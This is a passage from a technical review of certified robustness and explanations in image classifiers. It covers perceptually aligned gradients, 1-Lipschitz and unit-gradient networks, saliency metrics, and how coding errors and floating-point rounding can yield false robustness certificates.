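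A 1-Lipschitz constraint limits the length of a score's gradient but not how abruptly the gradient changes direction, so it does not guarantee a stable explanation. For example, the larger of two pixel values, max(x₁, x₂), is a 1-Lipschitz function and one of the two outputs of MaxMin. Its gradient is (1, 0) at the point (0.501, 0.5) and (0, 1) at (0.499, 0.5). Lowering the first pixel by 0.002 therefore changes the score by only 0.001 but moves the whole saliency map to the second pixel.

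### Meaningful gradients from adversarial training

*Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) credits Tsipras and colleagues with discovering that adversarially trained classifiers have gradients that look meaningful to people. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned.

Repeatedly changing an image's pixels to raise an ordinary convolutional network's score for a chosen class usually produces a grainy version of the original image. Santurkar and colleagues found that doing this with an adversarially trained network instead produces images that closely resemble the chosen class, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) recount in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* Similarly, large targeted attacks on 18-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10 added features of the target class only when the network was robust.

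The prevailing explanation is that robust networks learn features closer to those people use. This fits the earlier finding that ordinary networks can classify images using input directions that a small attack could overwrite. A robust network gains little from using those directions, so its gradient should contain less fine noise.

Kaur and colleagues found perceptually aligned gradients under randomized smoothing too, so these gradients do not depend on adversarial training. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them in networks trained against very small perturbations. These networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones but not highly robust, so a clear saliency map is weak evidence that a network can withstand attacks. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) reports the same kind of gradients in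 networks that label every pixel, and describes the exact reason for their link with robustness as unclear.

Theory has made more progress on why the maps are sparse, meaning that only a few pixels stand out. For a linear score w·x, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change the score by at most

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives this kind of penalty for two-layer ReLU networks. The sum is 1 for the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0) and 2 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), so an attack that changes each pixel by up to 0.1 can change the first score by 0.1 and the second by 0.2. Training therefore favours the first gradient, which has only one nonzero entry. Both gradients have ℓ2 length 1, so an ℓ2 attack can change both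 scores equally, and this argument is no reason to expect sparse maps from an ℓ2 Lipschitz constraint.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training typically made saliency maps sparser and more stable under changes to the input, but that the maps could change more under perturbations that preserved the prediction. To remedy this, the paper adds a small block that smooths the network's internal feature maps.

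### Gradients along the transport plan

For 1-Lipschitz networks trained with the hinge-KR loss, there is a mathematical reason to expect meaningful gradients. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) set it out in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. For an image x of the positive class with partner z in the optimal transport plan, the gradient of the optimal score f has length 1 and points directly away from z, as described earlier. Therefore

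z = x − ‖x − z‖ · ∇f(x).

Suppose f is 2.5 at x = (0, 0) and −2.5 at z = (3, 4), which is 5 away from x. The gradient at x is (−0.6, −0.8). Moving 2.5 against the gradient leads to the boundary at (1.5, 2), and moving another 2.5 leads to z. The smallest successful attack on x is therefore the first half of a path to an image of the other class.

In general, x − f(x)·∇f(x) is the nearest boundary point if the classes are far enough apart. The paper gives the condition as a target margin below twice the distance between the classes, but the margin should be below half that distance, because a 1-Lipschitz score cannot give a margin of m to two images of opposite classes less than 2m apart.

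The partner z need not be the image of the other class closest to x, because the plan minimises the average distance over all pairs. Serrurier and colleagues multiplied the step f(x)·∇f(x) by 5, 10 or 20 in many of their CelebA face examples, going well past the expected boundary to make the changes visible. These images show the direction of the change, such as opening a mouth or adding a moustache, but not the smallest change that alters the decision. On ImageNet, the method produced no convincing counterfactuals, possibly because transport between 1,000 classes is too complicated.

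### Saliency metrics and human alignment

Serrurier and colleagues compared 1-Lipschitz networks with ordinary ones of similar layout on four datasets. The ordinary networks used ReLU, batch normalization and cross-entropy. The Lipschitz networks used MaxMin, orthogonalized weights and the hinge-KR loss.

The fidelity metric replaces a fifth of the image with random noise and correlates the drop in the score with the total importance the saliency map gave to the replaced pixels. The instability metric is 1 minus the rank correlation between the saliency maps of nearby images, so lower is better.

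| Dataset | Fidelity, Lipschitz | Fidelity, ordinary | Instability, Lipschitz | Instability, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 | −0.001 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
| CelebA, moustache | 0.244 | 0.052 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.091 | 0.080 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.240 | 0.004 | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The Lipschitz networks did better in every comparison, though only slightly in fidelity on cats and dogs. Even their highest fidelity score is a weak correlation. Smoothness itself may also raise the fidelity score, since a gradient predicts the effect of a large change better when the slope varies little.

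Other results were less favourable. In a test that starts with a blank image and restores the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, the saliency map came last of six explanation methods on CelebA for both kinds of network. Serrurier and colleagues argue that their networks do not need SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. The distance between the saliency map and the SmoothGrad map was far smaller for the Lipschitz networks on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, but only 10% to 14% smaller on the two datasets with larger photographs.

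The two kinds of network differ in their constraint, activation, normalization and loss, so the comparison does not show that the transport loss is responsible. An earlier study by Fel and colleagues found better explanation scores for 1-Lipschitz networks trained without that loss.

Serrurier and colleagues also tested whether the maps highlight the same regions as people do. They used ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the important parts of about 200,000 ImageNet images. The alignment score is a rank correlation divided by the agreement between people, so a score of 1 means that a network's maps match people's markings as well as different people's markings match each other.

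| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet, % | Human alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 85.2 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.0 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, labelled "adv" | 74.8 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50, trained to match human maps | 77.0 | 0.44 |
| Lipschitz ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 0.54 |
| Lipschitz ResNet-50, twice the parameters | 70.0 | 0.57 |

The Lipschitz networks had the highest alignment of the more than 100 models compared. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement with people does not prove that a map describes the network's reasoning correctly. It does not show robustness either. The paper gives no certified accuracy for these networks. Their target margin was 0.05, apparently on colour values that had not been rescaled from 0 to 1, so their certificates could be tiny.

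The paper reports its main saliency metrics without an adversarially trained baseline. The row labelled "adv" is presumably an adversarially trained network, but the paper does not describe its training. Its accuracy is only 1.2 points below that of the ordinary network, which suggests that any attacks used in training were very small. The row is therefore poor evidence that adversarial training fails to improve human alignment.

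The only clear comparison uses BlockMNIST, whose images combine a handwritten digit with a second block that carries no information about the label. A good saliency map should ignore the second block. The table gives the percentage of the map's brightest pixels that fell in that block, for three definitions of "brightest".

| Network | Top 20% of pixels | Top 25% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.5 | 48.1 | 48.4 |
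| Adversarially trained | 16.7 | 24.2 | 29.9 |
| Lipschitz with hinge-KR loss | 16.8 | 26.0 | 32.9 |

Both robust networks did far better than the ordinary one, whose map was barely better than chance. Serrurier and colleagues claim an advantage over adversarial training, but in these figures the two methods are tied at first, and their network falls slightly behind as the share of pixels grows. They also took the results for the other two networks from an earlier paper instead of training all three under the same conditions.

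No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made a controlled comparison of the two approaches' explanations. The 2026 papers on sparsity and feature-map smoothing both focus on adversarial training. The existing evidence suggests that both approaches give better explanations than ordinary training, but it does not show which of the two is better.

### Scores that equal the distance to the boundary

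A certificate is exact if a model's score equals the signed distance to the decision boundary. In *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023) call such a model a signed distance classifier. They proved that if a score is smooth and its gradient has length 1 throughout an open region containing the boundary, then the score equals the signed distance near the boundary.

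In one dimension, f(x) = |x| − 1 has boundary points at −1 and 1. At x = 1.4, the score is 0.4, which equals the distance to the nearest boundary point. The halved function (|x| − 1)/2, from the earlier discussion of ReLU networks, gives a certified radius of only 0.2 there.

The result holds only near the boundary. Suppose a score is negative for all x below 0, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 2, falls to 1 at x = 3 and then rises again, always with slope 1 or −1. The only boundary point is 0, so x = 3 is at distance 3 from the boundary, but its score certifies a radius of only 1. A useful network whose gradient has length 1 wherever it is defined must have corners like those at x = 2 and x = 3, because the only smooth functions with a gradient of length 1 everywhere are affine.

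If f is an exact signed distance to the decision boundary, a single step from x to x − f(x)·∇f(x) reaches the nearest boundary point. Béthune and colleagues argued that this may make a model easier to interpret and is not a weakness, since the gradient gives the smallest counterfactual.

With more than two classes, the difference between any two scores must have a gradient of length 1. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues built a network that satisfies this almost everywhere. Each layer preserves the whole gradient passed back through it, so no layer can have more outputs than inputs. The rows of the last weight matrix are all a distance of 1 apart, which is true, for example, of perpendicular rows of length 1/√2. Because the weights already include the factor of √2, the certified radius is the full gap between the top two scores.

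To see how close the network came to an exact certificate, they used an optimiser to search for the nearest adversarial example and divided the certified radius by the distance to it. The table gives average ratios on CIFAR-10. The search allowed any colour values for normalized images, but only values from 0 to 1 for unnormalized images.

| Network | Normalized images | Unnormalized images |
|---|---|---|
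| ResNet-9, Cayley layers | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| BCOP, large | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| SOC, 5 layers | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Unit-gradient network | 0.96 | 0.70–0.71 |

On normalized images, the unit-gradient network's certified distance was 96% of the measured distance to an adversarial example, about twice the percentage for the SOC and BCOP networks. The true percentages may be higher, because the optimiser can miss the nearest adversarial example. On unnormalized images, even an exact certificate can be smaller than the measured distance, because the nearest boundary point may require invalid colour values.

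The tighter certificates came with lower accuracy. On normalized images, the best unit-gradient network reached 72.7%, compared with 79.0% for BCOP. On unnormalized images, the figures were 70.6% and 72.2%. Enlarging the unnormalized images from 32-by-32 to 256-by-256 pixels raised the unit-gradient network's accuracy to 78.5%. The paper reports that this version had the highest certified accuracy at every radius tested up to 0.5.

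That comparison is misleading because enlarging an image multiplies its distance to other images by about eight, which makes the same target margin easier to reach. A radius of 0.5 on the enlarged image corresponds to about 0.06 on the original. The other networks first shrank the images back to 32 by 32 pixels, so they did not benefit from the larger distances.

In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) learned a signed distance from examples of a single class. They used the hinge-KR loss to separate these examples from random noise, moved the noise along the gradient towards the boundary, and repeated the process. If the noise fills the space around the class except for a small gap, the optimal score is close to the signed distance to the edge of the class. Moving the noise also produces images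 that show what the network has learned to accept.

Béthune, Novello and colleagues measured how often the network gives a higher score to a random example of the learned class than to one from another class, so guessing gives 50%. The network reached 95.5% on MNIST but only 57.4% on CIFAR-10, below the 64.8% of Deep SVDD, an earlier neural method. When trained on cats and tested against dogs, it barely exceeded 55%. To explain the weak results on photographs, they point to the Euclidean distance between pixel values, which is a poor measure of how similar two photographs are.

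## How far a Lipschitz certificate can be trusted

The certified radius, margin/(√2·L), comes from a theorem that assumes exact real arithmetic, but the programs that run the classifier and compute L and the radius usually round their results. A coding error or enough rounding can therefore produce a certificate for an image even though a perturbation within that radius changes its predicted class.

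### False certificates from published code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the published code for GloRo networks, which have an extra class for "not certified". They found three flaws that an attacker could use to obtain false certificates.

One error was in power iteration. After each multiplication, the code divides the vector by its length to bring it back to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. In a layer with very small weights, this addition is larger than the length, so the vector keeps shrinking and the estimated spectral norm is too low. For a layer with a true spectral norm of 0.00001, the estimate was about 6% too low. The same kind of safeguard had inflated the first SLL certificates.

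Tobler and colleagues exploited the flaw by training an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halving the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubling those of the last. The two changes cancel in the product of the spectral norms, but the code's estimate for the shrunken layer became far too small. As a result, the code calculated a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the code had certified, so the network's true robust accuracy was at most about 13%.

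The code also mishandled ties. To find the runner-up, it excluded every class whose score equalled the top score, instead of only the predicted class. If all the scores were equal, no runner-up remained, and the code certified the input at any radius, although the input lay exactly on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent. The remaining flaw came from rounding. With weights around 10⁻³⁸, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of zero, which made every radius infinite.

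Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose tools check a proof of correctness against the code itself. The proof guarantees that if the program certifies an output, every input within the radius gets the same class. The program calculates with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic cannot round in the unsafe direction.

This rigour lowered certified accuracy very little on normally trained networks. The new certifier gave a CRA of 95.40% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 35.95% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141. These are 0.01 and 0.22 points below the GloRo code's figures for the same networks. But computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. The certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which are much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than the best convolutional networks.

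### Bounding the spectral norm from above

Even without coding errors, power iteration makes the certified radius too large if it stops early. It estimates the spectral norm of W by how much W stretches one particular vector, and this estimate is never more than the true norm.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, proposed a method that approaches the spectral norm from above. It starts with M₀ = W and repeats

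M_(k+1) = M_kᵀM_k.

After k steps, the estimate is the 2ᵏ-th root of the Frobenius norm of M_k. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never below the largest singular value. Each step squares every singular value, which makes the largest one dominate the sum, and the root undoes the squaring.

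The table compares the two methods on the earlier example, a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. Power iteration again starts from (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5811 | 2.2361 |
| 1 | 1.9554 | 2.0305 |
| 2 | 1.9971 | 2.0010 |
| 3 | 1.9998 | 2.000002 |

If power iteration started from (0, 1), it would return 1 at every step, half the true value. A random start makes this very unlikely, but power iteration is also slow when the two largest singular values are close together. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to within numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices rather than a matrix and a vector.

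For a convolution that wraps around at the edges, the method bounds the norm of the small matrix at each frequency and takes the largest bound. *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) also covers zero padding and convolutions that skip positions.

Orthogonal layers are the hardest case for Gram iteration because no singular value dominates. If 512 singular values all equal 1, the estimate starts at 22.6 and is still 1.0008 after 12 steps. A simpler bound works better for such layers:

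‖W‖² ≤ 1 + ‖WᵀW − I‖.

The Frobenius norm is safe to use on the right-hand side. If it equals 0.002, the spectral norm of W is at most about 1.001.

Gram iteration guarantees an upper bound only if the program accounts for rounding errors. Tobler and colleagues cut the numbers to 16 decimal places after each step, measure how much they removed and add that amount to the bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, does the large matrix multiplications in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic and adds a proven limit on the rounding error. This reduced the computation for the CIFAR-10 network from many hours to 19.5 seconds, and the bounds agreed to within about four parts in 100 billion.

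### Small errors across many layers

If each of 32 layers has a spectral norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the bound for the whole network is 1.001³² ≈ 1.032, and every radius computed with L = 1 is about 3% too large. An image with a reported radius of 36/255 has a proven radius of 34.9/255. The true Lipschitz constant may still be below 1, but the certificate no longer proves it.

Truncating a series can cause much larger errors. For 40 layers of skew orthogonal convolutions, keeping only the six terms used in training would raise the Lipschitz bound to about 6.3, so a certificate has to be computed with the twelve terms used for evaluation.

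A certificate depends only on the finished weights, so low-precision training does not by itself invalidate it. However, the finished matrices may not be exactly orthogonal. Rounding to the 16-bit format float16 can change a number by up to one part in 2,048. Rounding every entry of a 2,048-by-2,048 orthogonal matrix this way could raise its spectral norm from 1 to 1.022 in the worst case. Across the 96 orthogonal matrices of a 32-block LipNeXt network, these factors would multiply to a bound of about 8. The real effect should be far smaller, because the errors would have to line up in every matrix to reach that bound, but only measuring the finished weights can confirm this.

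LipNeXt regularly resets its weights to the nearest orthogonal matrices during training. If training ends with a reset, the final weights are orthogonal apart from rounding error. But Hu and colleagues present the reset as a way to keep training stable, and it does not prove an upper bound on the norms of the weight matrices. Converting the weights to a lower-precision format afterwards would round them again. Boissin and colleagues' numerical tests of individual layers revealed an activation with the wrong scale, but such tests do not bound the rounding error in a complete network.

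### Rounding when the network runs

Even an exact value of L does not guarantee that the certificate is correct, because a network that rounds its results is not a Lipschitz function. Rounding can make a score jump by a fixed amount between two inputs arbitrarily close together.

Murray found that the usual looseness of Lipschitz certificates does not compensate for these jumps. For each of the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified, Murray found 30 certified inputs with a differently classified input inside the certified radius. These radii were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic, but they reached 0.009, about 6% of 36/255, in 16-bit arithmetic. At the usual radii, a search over ordinary images with 256 levels per colour value found no false certificates for these networks.

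Someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and L stays the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so adding 0.03 to 1,000,000 and then subtracting 1,000,000 gives zero.

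The altered network still had 98.33% accuracy, and Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier declared 9,549 of its 10,000 test images robust at radius 0.3. Murray found a nearby image with a different prediction for 24 of them. The same method produced 370 false certificates on the CIFAR-10 network, 7.9% of the total.

Murray's remedy is to certify an image only if

margin − K·ε − (E_image + E_ball) > 0.

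K bounds how fast the gap between two scores can change, and is at most √2·L. E_image bounds the rounding error in that gap at the image, and E_ball bounds it at every input within ε. The proof needs both because it moves from the computed gap to the exact gap at the image, applies the Lipschitz bound, and then moves back to the computed gap at the perturbed input. In the earlier example with L = 1 and a margin of 0.45, the Lipschitz term at ε = 72/255 is 0.40, so the certificate holds only if the two rounding terms add up to less than about 0.05.

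The program computes these terms by tracking the error through the network. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adds new error in proportion to the size of its input. The program also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

The table gives CRA in per cent for networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds. EMNIST-ByClass contains handwritten characters in 62 classes.

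| Dataset | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10. The EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network, so Murray attributes the difference to the task. The rounding terms grow with the length of the image vector, while the Lipschitz term grows with the radius. The largest input length the bound has to cover is about 207 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 35 times on EMNIST. For a 224-by-224 photograph with colour values around half their maximum, the length is nearly 1,400 times a radius of 36/255, so rounding may be a greater obstacle to strict certificates on ImageNet.

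The method certified no images in 16-bit arithmetic (float16). At this precision, it rejects any network with a layer that has 2,048 or more inputs, which would exclude the wider LipNeXt networks. Running a finished network in 32-bit arithmetic avoids this limit. Murray tested only fully connected networks, although the theory probably extends to convolutions. The proof covers the mathematics but not the Python program that carries out the check.

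### What certificates and attack tests leave out

A sound ℓ2 certificate covers only changes up to a given Euclidean length, and it converts into a very small radius for ℓ∞ attacks. Raising every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 5 levels is a change of length 1.09, which people would hardly notice but which exceeds the largest radius at which these networks are usually certified. Small shifts and rotations can also exceed the certified radius. The network may still classify all these changed images correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

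An attack test in one norm has the same gap, but testers can extend it to any change they know how to search for. Extending a certificate requires a suitable distance and a new bound for each layer. Brau and colleagues describe such an extension for text, where the certified radius is a number of edits.

A certificate can also apply to a wrong prediction. Ignoring rounding, Murray's program certified 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but only 35.95% were both certified and correctly classified. So about 22% of the certificates were for wrong predictions, compared with 0.4% on MNIST.

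Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the deployed network on the altered image, which also accounts for the effects of rounding. On the CIFAR-10 network, Murray's attacks succeeded on at least 33.4% of the test images. Another 20.5% had neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example, so it is unknown whether the network is robust on them.

An attack score also applies only to the images in the test set, so it gives no safe radius for a new image. A Lipschitz network can compute one for every input it receives.

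Attacks are still useful for checking a certifier, because one success inside a certified radius reveals an error. But attacks can easily miss small errors. SLL's first published CRA at 108/255 was four points too high but still well below the network's accuracy under AutoAttack. A 3% error in L would be even harder to detect this way, since most certified radii end well before the nearest adversarial example.
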